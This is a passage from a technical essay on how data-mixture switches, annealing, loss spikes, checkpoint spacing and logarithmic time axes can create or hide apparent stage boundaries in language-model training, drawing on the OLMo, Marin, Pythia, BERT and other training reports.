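Trinity Large, a 400-billion-weight language model that uses about 13 billion weights for any one token, was trained in planned stages. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, plot its unsmoothed training loss and mark where they increased the batch size and switched data mixtures. More developers should do this, since it lets readers immediately discount apparent stage boundaries at those points. The batch size rose from about 101 to 134 million tokens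 after 4.9 trillion tokens. The three mixtures divided the 17 trillion training tokens in the ratio 13:4:3, so the switches came at about 11 and 14.5 trillion. Each switch increased the share of code, mathematics and science.

The second switch also coincided with a change in how the program assembled its batches. Until then, a long document could fill several consecutive training sequences, which gave some batches too much of one topic. Just before the third phase, Sirovatka and colleagues added a buffer from which the program takes pieces of many documents at random. Their measure of imbalance, the largest loss on any part of a batch minus the average, fell by a factor of 4.2, and the variance of the loss from step to step fell by a factor of 2.4.

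They caution that the new data make it hard to compare the two phases directly. In a small experiment, adding the buffer reduced the imbalance by 46%, but its share of the reduction in the full run is unknown. A method that detects stages from the variability of the loss would find a boundary here whether or not the model had begun to learn anything different.

### Separating the new data from the annealing

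Many developers end pretraining with *mid-training*, a short period that combines a falling learning rate (annealing) with selected data. Benchmark scores often jump during this period. The OLMo 2 developers separated the two causes by starting several runs from one 7-billion-weight checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens. In each run, the learning rate fell linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens, and only the data differed. One run kept the pretraining mixture.

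| Run | Multiple-choice questions | Questions with written answers | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before annealing | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Old mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web text and reference works | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Same filtered web text, with mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Same, with mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

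Annealing on the old data gave 4.4 of the 6.1 points that the last mixture gained on multiple-choice questions, and 2.0 of the 3.3 points on MMLU. (The report's text gives the MMLU gain as 20 points, a slip for 2.0.) On questions with written answers it gave only 1.3 of 7.0 points. It did nothing for school mathematics (GSM8K), where the new data raised the score by 18 points or more. The GSM8K sample has only 200 questions and a standard error of about 3 points, so the fall to 27.0 with the old data is noise, but the rise with the new data is too large to be.

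With only a before-and-after comparison, all of these gains would have seemed to come from the new data. The control still has two limitations. The run on the old mixture includes 50 billion tokens of extra training, though that adds only about 1% to the 4 trillion. There was also no run with the new data and no learning-rate decay, so it's unclear whether the model would have learned the mathematics as well at a high learning rate.

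For the final 7-billion-weight model, the developers averaged the weights of three runs that had trained on the same data in different orders. The GSM8K score rose from 24.1 at the end of pretraining to 67.5 after mid-training, but this gain combines the effects of annealing, weight averaging and a better data mixture than any in the table.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the next generation, made this control routine. To test a new source, the team mixes 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, anneals on the mixture, and compares the model with one annealed on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Both models have the same schedule and length. In a 5-billion-token version of this test, synthetic reasoning data raised GSM8K from the web-only control's 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions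 raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2.

The Olmo 3 developers report some of their other gains, including most of those for individual maths sources, relative to the checkpoint before annealing, so these gains include whatever the annealing itself contributed.

Marin ran similar tests for its 8B model, mixing 70% pretraining data with 30% of a candidate source and comparing the result with a control trained on pretraining data alone. Papers, encyclopedia articles and other sources considered high quality lowered the loss on validation sets of the same kind but led to worse performance than the control on benchmark tasks. The developers think these sources contain too few multiple-choice questions and other texts that teach a model to follow examples. Results improved once they replaced half of the candidate source with FLAN, a collection of written tasks. A study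 that tracked only validation loss on papers and encyclopedia articles would have reported progress even though most of the tested abilities had declined.

### When a curriculum teaches the network something

A *curriculum* is a planned order of training data. Switching to new data causes a model to acquire an ability if its score on a fixed test rises, doesn't rise in a control run with the old data and the same learning-rate schedule, and rises at a different time when the experimenter moves the switch. The change in ability is then real, but the experimenter imposed it by changing the data.

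The clearest example in the Olmo 3 experiments is a test of filling in a missing section of a program. The developers annealed on 100 billion tokens of several mixtures. The model whose mixture left out code and mathematics scored 0.1 on this test. A mixture weighted toward code, mathematics and reasoning scored 37.7, and the final balanced mixture scored 31.7. Some of the code in the final mixture had its middle cut out and moved to the end, as in the test. Annealing without such data left the score near zero, so the data supplied the ability, or at least the format it needs.

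Gains in ability are hard to separate from changes in format. In one OLMo 2 experiment, training on about 200 million tokens of mathematics, 0.005% of what the model had already trained on, raised its score on a sample of GSM8K from 28.5 to 63.5. That seems too little data to teach arithmetic from scratch. The model more probably learned to lay out solutions step by step and to make fewer mistakes in calculations it could already partly do. In a related test, maths problems with answers written as code lowered the score to 25.0, while the same problems rewritten in ordinary language raised it to 65.5, though the second run was about twice as long.

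Data format alone can also cause a large drop in a benchmark score. When the Olmo 3 developers added special tokens that mark chat turns to the mid-training data, the model began to produce those tokens in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the model scored 46.0. The zero came mainly from the program that extracts the answers, so it would be wrong to report that the model lost its mathematical ability at this stage. Testing each checkpoint with two or three prompt formats catches most errors of this kind.

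Leaked test questions can raise a score as well as lower it. The Olmo 3 developers compared otherwise matched anneals on data with and without the leaked questions. Scores on two reading comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD, and on one mathematics test were noticeably higher with the leaks, whereas GSM8K scores were higher without them, as at Marin.

A change of data can have little effect if it comes too late in training. The developers of Llama 3 annealed on maths problems and found strong gains for their 8-billion-parameter model but none for their 405-billion-parameter model. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) suggests that the larger model trained on the problems too briefly and at too low a learning rate to benefit, rather than having nothing left to learn from them. Its learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero over the last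 40 million tokens, and each step used 16 million tokens, so the whole phase lasted only two or three steps. In the same paper, a 3.9-billion-parameter model benefited most from additional data when it came halfway through the added training rather than at the end.

Testing whether data order matters requires a control run trained on the same data in a different order. *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024) compares a run that trains on two data blends in separate phases with one that mixes them at random over the same trillion tokens. If the mixed run acquires the same abilities, the second phase determined when they appeared but was not necessary for them.

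*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) controls for content more strictly. It retrained the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model from the same initial weights on the same batches, except for the data inserted for its experiments, and lowered the learning rate to zero between steps 90,000 and 100,000. For comparison, it continued training the original model from its step-90,000 checkpoint with the same learning-rate decay and no insertions. The two models share their seed, their schedule and nearly all of their data, so a difference between them should come from the inserted text. The modified run took 15 days on one machine with eight GPUs.

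## Loss spikes

A fault in the data order can move the training loss while the network barely changes. In a *loss spike* the network itself gets worse: the loss jumps within a few steps and usually falls back soon afterwards. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open language models, use a definition that a program can apply. They compare the loss $y_t$ at each step with its recent history:

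$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\;\text{MAD}_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over the preceding 1% of the run, and $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of the losses in that window from $m_t$. If the noise is normally distributed, the constant makes $z_t$ approximately a number of standard deviations. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps. In the largest model, the loss once rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a $z_t$ of about 15. An ordinary fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, and a rise of more than about 0.06 would have counted as a spike.

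### What causes spikes

One cause of loss spikes is an update too large for the curvature of the loss, as in the catapults that can occur during warmup. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model of two weights whose product should equal 1. The solutions form a curved valley, and the curvature across it is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so the valley is steepest where one weight is large and the other small. At a learning rate of 0.95, the stability limit $2/\eta$ is 2.11. A run that starts where the curvature exceeds this limit overshoots, and its loss rises tenfold within two steps. It then settles at a different solution, where the curvature is 2.01 and the loss is low again.

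Adam can overshoot even when the curvature never changes. The simplest test in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ at learning rates far below the ordinary limit of 2. Let $v$ be Adam's running average of squared gradients. As $\theta$ approaches the minimum, the gradients and $\sqrt{v}$ both shrink, so the effective rate $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ grows. With Adam's usual momentum of 0.9, the limit on the effective rate is $2 \times 1.9/0.1 = 38$, and the spikes began at about that value.

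The running average $v$ then reacts too slowly to stop the overshoot. Suppose that, with default settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a gradient becomes ten times larger and stays there. After ten steps, the gradient's average has risen to 6.9 times its old value but $\sqrt{v}$ to only 1.4 times, so the update is nearly five times its usual size. Bai and colleagues found that lowering $\beta_2$ reduced the spikes.

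Loss spikes also occur when attention scores grow too large. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token by multiplying a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from the earlier one, then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If two tokens score 2.0 and 1.9, they get 52% and 48% of the attention. If the queries and keys both grow tenfold, the scores become 200 and 190, and the first token gets 99.995%. A 6% rise in the second score now gives that token 80% of the attention, whereas before the growth it would have given it only 50%. *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) reports that the developers of the language model Kimi K2 traced their spikes mainly to jumps in the attention scores of certain heads. *QK-norm* addresses the problem by rescaling queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them.

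Unusual batches often set off a spike, but they don't seem to be enough on their own to cause one. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained small language models at high learning rates to provoke spikes. When they skipped the batch that triggered a spike and restored the optimizer's earlier state, another spike soon followed. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes but made the models learn worse.

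The largest K2-Horizon model shows the same dependence on the state of the network. Near step 199,555 its loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the developers resumed from step 199,500. Six of the restarted runs reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within four steps. A replay from step 196,000 passed the same point without a spike. If the replays read the same batches, as restarts normally do, those batches led to spikes with one set of weights but not with another.

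Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues describe runs in which the loss looks healthy for most of training, then spikes and never recovers. Adam makes the output scores for all words drift together. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But between 128 and 256, the 16-bit format common in training can represent only whole numbers, so scores of 200.3 and 200.4 both become 200. Over five seeds of a 28-million-weight model, runs with the output layer entirely in 16 bits failed first, those with partial 16-bit arithmetic failed later, and those with 32 bits stayed stable. The turning point in such a run is a real change in what the network computes, but numerical precision determines its timing.

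### How a spike passes for a stage boundary

A spike adds a local maximum to the loss and can add a peak or trough to any other measure taken during it. Suppose a test score is 50 at every checkpoint except one inside a spike, where it is 20. The break formula that Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used on BERT gives (50 − 20) − (20 − 50) = 60 at that checkpoint, and would place the boundary there even if the score later began a genuine climb of 30 points. On a rising LLC curve, a bump adds a peak and a trough, so the method of Hoogland and colleagues could report two extra boundaries and a short stage between them unless smoothing removed the bump.

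A saved checkpoint can fall inside a loss spike. The first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run lasted 210,000 steps and had 83 spikes in the history that led to the final model. Half lasted four steps or fewer, but some were much longer. If the average was ten steps, spikes covered 0.4% of the phase. The developers usually kept one checkpoint every 5,000 steps, or about 42 for the phase, so the chance that at least one fell inside a spike is about 15%. This chance is small for one run, but not for a study that covers many runs or uses closely spaced checkpoints.

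*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow loss spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect performance, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. Benchmark scores can also collapse at one checkpoint without any spike in the loss. During K2-Horizon's mid-training, the 3.7-billion-weight model lost about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 15 on GSM8K at a single checkpoint. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. Because the loss log doesn't show such a dip, identifying one requires evaluating a neighbouring checkpoint as well.

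The shift in the weights remains after the loss recovers. In the two-weight model, the curvature and the overall size of the weights are permanently lower after the spike. A hidden Markov model fitted to weight statistics could therefore place the rest of the run in a new state. Spikes can also leave the loss at a higher level, which looks even more like a new stage. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) calls these "irreversible steps" and reports none in models with fewer than 10 layers.

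The learning-rate schedule probably also affects when spikes happen. In *K2-V2*, whose rate decayed from early on, the vast majority of spikes fell in the first 40% of training. Spikes spread evenly over a run would put 40% of them there. In the six K2-Horizon pretraining runs that kept the rate at its peak, 43% to 67% of spikes came that early, compared with 91% in the one run with a decaying rate. That run also trained the smallest model, so the schedule is the likely reason for the difference, but model size could also explain it. A division of K2-V2's training into a turbulent stage and a calm one might therefore reflect its learning-rate schedule.

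### Marin 32B

Marin's developers publicly documented the frequent loss spikes in their 32B run and their many attempts to fix them. They started with the Llama 3 architecture, without QK-norm, because their 8-billion-parameter model had been stable without it. For about 70,000 steps training went roughly as expected, except that the loss spiked far more often than it had in the smaller model. (Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the persistent spikes to about step 70,000, but Marin's more detailed retrospective reports them throughout the first phase.) The loss recovered quickly each time, and several people outside the project advised the developers that such spikes were acceptable.

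The developers nevertheless tried to stop them:

| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Lowered the cap on the gradient's size from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Capped updates more than 2 standard deviations above the recent average | Perhaps milder spikes |
| Not dated | Skipped steps with outlying updates | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Rebuilt the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint | Stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes |
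| 80,000 | Replaced AdamW with Muon, another optimizer | Looked better at first, then diverged |

The update cap was accidentally off between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made the instability worse. The developers noticed that updates became unusually large first, then gradients, and then the loss. Capping the gradient probably failed because the updates had already grown by the time the gradients did. The order doesn't identify the root cause, though, since an oversized update can't raise the measured loss until the next step.

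Large gradients gave little advance warning of loss spikes in K2-Horizon either. Its developers modelled the chance that a spike begins at each step. A one-standard-deviation increase in the log gradient norm over the last ten steps multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 1.9, while increases 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably change them. The developers suspect that the rise in the last ten steps is already part of the spike.

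Around step 80,000, the Marin run had what its developers call a "Bad Spike". The spike was small, but the loss didn't return to its previous plateau. In the later shift that the developers attributed to the shuffle, by contrast, the validation losses didn't change. Two restarts from step 80,000 failed, and replacing the optimizer's state helped only temporarily, which suggests that the problem lay in the weights or the architecture.

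The developers then added QK-norm and continued from the same weights, raising the learning rate back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped, recovered, and never spiked again. Growing attention scores are therefore the most plausible cause of the spikes, although the new warmup, introduced at the same time, could also have stopped them.

Marin's informal report from the time gives a recovery time of about 6.5 billion tokens, after which the loss overshot and then settled slightly below its old level. The retrospective gives about 10 billion, which is the better figure because the smaller one marks only when the loss first caught up.

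Even after 10 billion tokens, or about 300 steps, the learning rate would have been only about 30% of its peak if it rose linearly. The low rate may explain the overshoot, which the developers attribute to the warmup. The new run can't be fairly compared with the old one until the rate is back at its peak, after about 34 billion tokens.

The switch at step 80,000 changed the formula that the attention heads use to compute their scores, so any measure based on attention patterns could jump there. The loss also became permanently less variable. A researcher with only the checkpoints might describe the second half of the run as a mature, stable stage, without knowing that the developers had replaced part of the network.

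Sirovatka and colleagues report no loss spikes in training Trinity Large or its two smaller relatives. All three models had QK-norm from the start, along with gated attention (an extra factor that can turn an attention head's output down) and Muon for most of the weights. These models differ from Marin's in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference prevented the spikes.

Sirovatka and colleagues also suspect that unbalanced batches make large models unstable. In a small experiment, their document buffer made extreme gradients much rarer, lowering the kurtosis of the gradient norm from 187 to 14.6. Kurtosis grows with the number of extreme values and is 3 for a normal distribution. But Trinity Large trained on its first 14.5 trillion tokens without the buffer and had no spikes then either, so unbalanced batches alone were not enough to cause them.

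### Do spikes change the solution?

Marin's developers heard from many people that a spike is harmless if the loss returns quickly to its old path. The narrow spikes in Ling's training support this, as do the many single-step spikes in K2-Horizon after which training continued. But this evidence consists of losses and benchmark scores, and two networks with the same loss can differ in internal structure.

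Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *Catapults in SGD*. They argue that spikes in the training loss of SGD are catapults, and that these help the network learn useful features. Their experiments used small networks and compared the input directions the trained network responds to with those that matter for the true function. Smaller batches produced more catapults, a closer match and better test performance. But smaller batches also add gradient noise at every step, so the noise could cause both the spikes and the better features.

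Thilak (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, describes a cycle late in training with Adam in which the last layer's weights grow rapidly, the loss spikes, and the weights stop growing until the next cycle. These cycles often accompanied grokking, but many of the one-layer transformers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) grokked without loss spikes, with the help of weight decay.

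*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the slingshot to rounding. The loss gradient pushes the score of the right answer up and the scores of the wrong answers down, and in exact arithmetic these pushes sum to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the push on the right answer rounds to exactly zero once its score exceeds all others by about 16. The small pushes on the wrong answers remain, so the average weight vector of the last layer drifts, and this drift amplifies itself.

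Eventually the lead of some examples shrinks below the threshold and their gradient returns. By then Adam's $\sqrt{v}$ is tiny, so the update is more than 40 times its previous size and the loss rises to the level of random guessing. Using 64 bits for only the loss computation removed the spikes, as did a correction that made the pushes sum to zero again.

On modular division, test accuracy nevertheless jumped with each spike, reaching 100% after 500,000 training steps. Each jump is a real change in what the network computes, although an arithmetic error set its timing. Testing whether the spikes caused the improvement requires comparing test accuracy with a matching run without them, and the 64-bit version is a natural candidate. The result may not carry over to language models, where Liu and colleagues also found rounding to zero, on roughly 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step, but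 no slingshot spikes.

Bai and colleagues found that, even in controlled runs, the test loss improved after some spikes, got worse after others, and in some cases never recovered. A general answer to whether spikes matter is therefore unlikely, and each spike has to be assessed separately.

### Before, after and avoided

Testing whether a loss spike changed what a network learned requires three checkpoints: one from before the spike, one from after the loss has recovered, and one from a run forked from the first checkpoint that reaches the same step as the second without spiking. Comparing only the first two would not separate the effect of the spike from ordinary learning between them. Suppose a score for induction heads is 0.60 before the spike and 0.70 after recovery. If the fork without the spike also reaches 0.70, ordinary training explains the rise. If the fork reaches only 0.62, the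 spike probably contributed.

Batch order alone makes forks differ, so comparing one fork that spiked with one that avoided the spike can mislead. With several of each, a researcher can compare the gap between the two groups with the spread within each group. The comparison should cover the loss on separate kinds of text, the attention patterns of individual heads, the effect of removing those heads, and the LLC or curvature, and it should be repeated at several later steps. If the two groups become more alike, the spike was a temporary deviation. If they have the same loss but keep different heads or abilities, the return to the old loss path did not show that the model had returned to its old solution.

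Avoiding the spike is difficult because lowering the learning rate for a few hundred steps could itself change what the network learns. The researcher can measure that effect by applying the same cut to a stretch of training without a spike. Skipping the batch that triggers the spike changes less, but Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that this may only postpone the spike, so the fork could spike before the comparison is over.

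A rollback sometimes produces a fork that avoids the spike, without a separate experiment. In the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run, a spike began at step 84,114 and pushed the loss from 0.9 to 5.4. The developers abandoned that branch at step 84,547 and resumed from step 82,001, and the replay passed the same steps without a spike. They stopped the spiked branch before its loss had recovered, so there is no recovered network to compare with the replay. Running such a branch for a few thousand more steps and keeping its checkpoints would provide one. Two of the 410-million-weight Pythia seeds also spiked, and at that size it takes much less compute to run several forks with and without the spike.

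## Checkpoint spacing and the time axis

The training program logs the loss at every step, so the log records even a one-step spike. Most other measures, such as test scores, attention patterns and LLC estimates, need the weights, so researchers can compute them only at steps where a checkpoint was saved. Checkpoint spacing therefore limits how precisely researchers can date a change. It can also create spurious boundaries, because some measures depend on the spacing as well as on the network. The choice between a linear and a logarithmic time axis can create them too.

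### Locating a change between two saved steps

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) lists 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step trains on about 2.1 million tokens.

Suppose an ability forms between steps 600 and 800, and consecutive checkpoints are saved at steps 512 and 1,000. The first checkpoint lacks the ability and the second has it, so the score jumps once across 488 steps, or about a billion tokens. A gradual change from step 520 to step 990 would give the same two scores, as would a change in a single step, so calling the change "abrupt" based on these checkpoints can only mean that it took less time than the gap between them.

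A quick change can also look slow. If the ability forms between steps 900 and 1,100, the checkpoint at step 1,000 is saved when the ability is only partly formed, and the score appears to climb from step 512 to step 2,000.

Two changes have a known order only if a checkpoint falls between them. If one structure forms at step 600 and another that depends on it forms at step 900, both are missing from a checkpoint at step 512 and present in the next one at step 1,000. A researcher can't tell from these checkpoints which formed first, however many seeds they examine.

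The date a study reports also depends on its rule for locating a change between checkpoints. Suppose a score stays at 10 until step 23,000 and climbs to 40 by step 25,000, but checkpoints are saved every 20,000 steps. If a researcher draws straight lines between the saved values, the climb seems to begin at step 20,000, and the break formula that Chen and colleagues used on BERT would mark that step. A researcher who reports the first checkpoint with the high score would give step 40,000.

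Researchers often evaluate only some of the available checkpoints to save computation. Van der Wal and colleagues tested accuracy and agreement between seeds at the early checkpoints, then at steps 1,000, 3,000, 13,000, 23,000 and so on. They describe one learning phase from about step 1,000 to 10,000 and another from 10,000 to 100,000. Agreement between the answers of different seeds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 around step 10,000. But step 3,000 was the only checkpoint they tested between steps 1,000 and 13,000, so the tests can only place the end of the decline between steps 3,000 and 13,000.

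Widely spaced checkpoints can make seeds seem to agree more closely than they do. Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted Hu and colleagues' hidden Markov model to weight statistics. In the model with 160 million weights, the first change of state came at step 2,000 with a standard deviation of zero across seeds, which means only that every seed changed state between the same two checkpoints. If the true times were spread evenly over the 1,000 steps between those checkpoints, their standard deviation would be about 290 steps.

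### A transition that fell into one gap

The grammar transition in BERT shows how much widely spaced checkpoints can hide. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT models that differ only in initial weights and data order, so that other researchers could separate the effects of BERT's training recipe from the quirks of one trained model. For five of the runs, they also released intermediate checkpoints, saved every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that.

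Chen and colleagues checked these five runs for the sequence they had found in their own three, in which the parsing score jumped first and the grammar score rose later, during the same steep drop in the loss. By step 20,000 the parsing score had spiked and levelled off. The rise in the grammar score also seemed to be over, and the loss fell much more slowly from then on. They conclude that the results agree with theirs, but that the checkpoints are too far apart to show when the parsing score spiked or to show a clear break in the grammar score.

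So the five runs support the claim that BERT acquires this structure early and quickly, but they can't be used to test the more interesting claim, that the structure came before the grammatical ability. The learning-rate warmup in these runs also ended at step 10,000, inside the same gap between checkpoints. In Chen and colleagues' own runs, the drop came well after warmup. In the MultiBERTs, it may have come before, at or after the end of warmup, and no analysis of the released checkpoints can determine which.

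A full run of two million steps took Sellam and colleagues about 4.5 days on 16 processors, so rerunning the first 20,000 steps would take a little over an hour. Saving every 500 steps would produce 40 checkpoints of about 0.4 gigabytes each. To date the change in the original run, the rerun would have to start from the same initial weights and read the data in the same order. A rerun with a new seed could still test whether the two onsets occur in the same order.

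A gap between checkpoints can also make separate changes look like one. When Chen and colleagues suppressed attention to syntactic neighbours, their model improved first at predicting words from long contexts and then from successively shorter ones. In ordinary training, it improved at every context length at once. This suggests that the ordinary model learns in one large breakthrough what the altered model learns in several small ones. But Chen and colleagues note that the ordinary transition comes later in the run, where they saved checkpoints less often, so they may have missed a similar sequence.

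### Changes that reverse before the next checkpoint

Some changes don't show up in the checkpoints because the network recovers before the next one is saved. Suppose a network classifies one set of images with 90% accuracy and then starts training on a second set. Accuracy on the first set falls to 40% within 50 steps and climbs back to 88% by step 1,000. Testing only at the end of each training period would show just two percentage points of forgetting. Researchers who train networks on one task after another call the temporary drop a *stability gap*.

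Switching the data mixture late in a language model's pretraining could produce the same pattern. Benchmark scores briefly collapsed in one K2-Horizon model, which was visible only because a checkpoint happened to fall during the collapse. Testing a few fixed validation sets every 10 or 20 steps after a planned switch would catch most such drops. The training program can run these tests as it trains, without saving the weights.

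An unstable ability can look stable for the same reason. Suppose a network acquires a skill at step 3,100, loses it at 3,400, has it again from 4,200 to 4,700, and keeps it from 5,300 on. Checkpoints at steps 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 lack the skill, and the one at 6,000 has it. The skill then seems to appear only once, between steps 5,000 and 6,000, although the network first had it at step 3,100.

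### Distances between consecutive checkpoints

Many studies measure change by comparing each checkpoint with the one before it, using the distance the weights moved, the change in outputs, or the angle between the two checkpoints' internal representations. A longer gap leaves more time for change, so the result depends on checkpoint spacing. How strongly it depends on spacing varies with how the network changes during training.

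If the weights move in a constant direction by a distance $v$ per step, two checkpoints $g$ steps apart are a distance $vg$ apart. If each step instead has length $s$ and a random direction, the distance is about $s\sqrt{g}$, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the step lengths then add.

The table applies both rules to the Pythia grid, with $v = s = 1$. Nothing about the motion changes anywhere in the run.

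| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Distance, constant direction | Per step | Distance, random directions | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64 | 64 | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 488 | 488 | 1 | 22 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 0.032 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 0.032 |

In both cases the distance grows from checkpoint to checkpoint until step 2,000 and then stays constant. A plot of it would seem to show a network that changes faster and faster and then at a steady rate, with a boundary between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but that boundary is only where the gaps between checkpoints stop growing.

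Dividing the distance between checkpoints by the gap works for motion in a constant direction, where the rate is 1 throughout. For random motion, it replaces one kink with another. The rate falls until step 2,000 and is constant afterwards, so the network seems to slow down and then settle. Dividing by the square root of the gap would correct the random case but not the directed one.

In the third kind of motion, weights bounce around a minimum. Once the bouncing reaches a steady state, the distance between two checkpoints saved far enough apart doesn't depend on the number of training steps between them, so any division by that number introduces a false trend. A real network combines all three kinds of motion, probably in proportions that change during training.

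If checkpoints are evenly spaced, a researcher can measure which kind of motion dominates. On the Pythia grid, they can compare the checkpoint at step 10,000 with those at 11,000, 12,000 and 14,000. The three distances should be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 for motion in a constant direction, about 1 : 1.4 : 2 for random motion, and 1 : 1 : 1 for settled bouncing. Before step 1,000 the gaps between checkpoints are too irregular for this test. Comparisons across the whole run are safest between pairs of checkpoints the same number of steps apart, which requires saving more checkpoints in the first 1,000 steps.

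A curve measured on Pythia has the shape that the checkpoint spacing would produce. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers on each checkpoint to read linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal state. They computed the angle between the classifiers of consecutive checkpoints. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed flat until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20° by the end of training. All five model sizes followed nearly the same curve.

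The researchers connect the curve with the learning rate, which they describe as peaking around step 2,000, when warmup ends. The first 1,000-step gap on the full grid also ends at step 2,000, so the schedule and the spacing could each explain a bend at that checkpoint. Induction heads form at about that time too. The similarity between model sizes doesn't help separate the effects of schedule and spacing, because every size had the same schedule and grid. The later fall is better evidence of a change in the network or its schedule, since it happened while the gaps were equal.

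Angles are harder to correct than distances because they are bounded. If a classifier's direction is an arrow of length 1, moving its tip sideways by 1, 2 or 4 turns it by 45°, 63° or 76° respectively. An angle can level off while the underlying motion continues at the same speed, so dividing the angle by the gap between checkpoints has no clear meaning.

Random error in test scores also distorts the estimated rate of improvement more when checkpoints are closer together. If each score has an independent random error of 0.01, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.014. Dividing by the number of steps between checkpoints gives an error of 0.014 per step for a gap of one step and 0.000014 for a gap of 1,000 steps. A plot of the rate of improvement along the Pythia grid would therefore fluctuate wildly at first and then settle down even if the true rate were constant, and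 readers could mistake the change for the start of a stable stage.

The grid also affects two methods from earlier sections. Chen and colleagues plotted the BERT transition against the length of the path the weights had travelled, which they measured by adding up the distances between saved checkpoints. For purely random motion on the Pythia grid, the first 512 steps would add 53 units to the path, while each later gap of 1,000 steps would add only 32. The axis is therefore compressed where checkpoints are further apart. Chen and colleagues saved less often later in the run, so this may have made the transition look more abrupt. Their plots against the size of the weights and the distance from the starting point don't have this weakness.

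In the hidden Markov model, which ignores the length of the gaps between checkpoints, a 10% chance of leaving a state at each checkpoint means that the state lasts ten gaps on average. Ten gaps cover 512 steps at the start of the Pythia grid and 10,000 steps later on. Under the fitted model, early states therefore have a much shorter expected duration in training steps than late ones.

### What a logarithmic axis does to a curve

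The Pythia grid suits a plot with a logarithmic time axis, on which each doubling of the step number takes up the same width. This makes the early part of a run visible, whereas on a linear axis 30 centimetres wide, the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps take up only about 2 millimetres.

The change of axis also changes the slope of every curve. If $f(t)$ is a measure at step $t$, its slope on the logarithmic axis is

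$$\frac{df}{d\ln t} = t\,\frac{df}{dt}$$

A logarithmic time axis scales a curve's slope in proportion to the step number, so late changes look steeper than on a linear axis. A 1,000-step change fills 30% of the width between two powers of ten if it starts at step 1,000, but 0.4% if it starts at step 100,000.

A loss that decays exponentially, $f(t) = e^{-t/T}$, is steepest at the first step on an ordinary time axis and flattens steadily, with no inflection. On a logarithmic axis, its slope is $-(t/T)\,e^{-t/T}$, so the curve is nearly flat when $t$ is much smaller or much larger than $T$ and steepest at $t = T$. With $T$ = 1,000, the loss has fallen by 10% at step 105 and by 90% at step 2,303, and the plot shows a plateau, a drop centred on step 1,000 and another plateau. But nothing special happens at step 1,000, since the loss shrinks by the same factor in every stretch of 1,000 steps.

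A formula for finding onsets would err in the same way. Suppose an ability rises as $1 - e^{-t/T}$, so that it grows fastest at the start of training and ever more slowly afterwards. On a logarithmic time axis, the rise accelerates most sharply at about $0.38\,T$. The break formula with a small $\Delta$ would place the onset there, although the ability had been improving since the first step.

A quadratic loss with two directions of different curvature falls as the sum of two exponentials, for example $e^{-t/100} + e^{-t/10{,}000}$. On a logarithmic time axis, this curve has two drops separated by a flatter stretch, which is flattest near step 650, so it appears to have an extra stage. On a linear axis, the same curve has no flat stretch there and keeps getting less steep. The network does learn the two directions at different speeds, but the boundary near step 650 comes from the logarithmic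 axis.

### Which plateaus survive a change of axis

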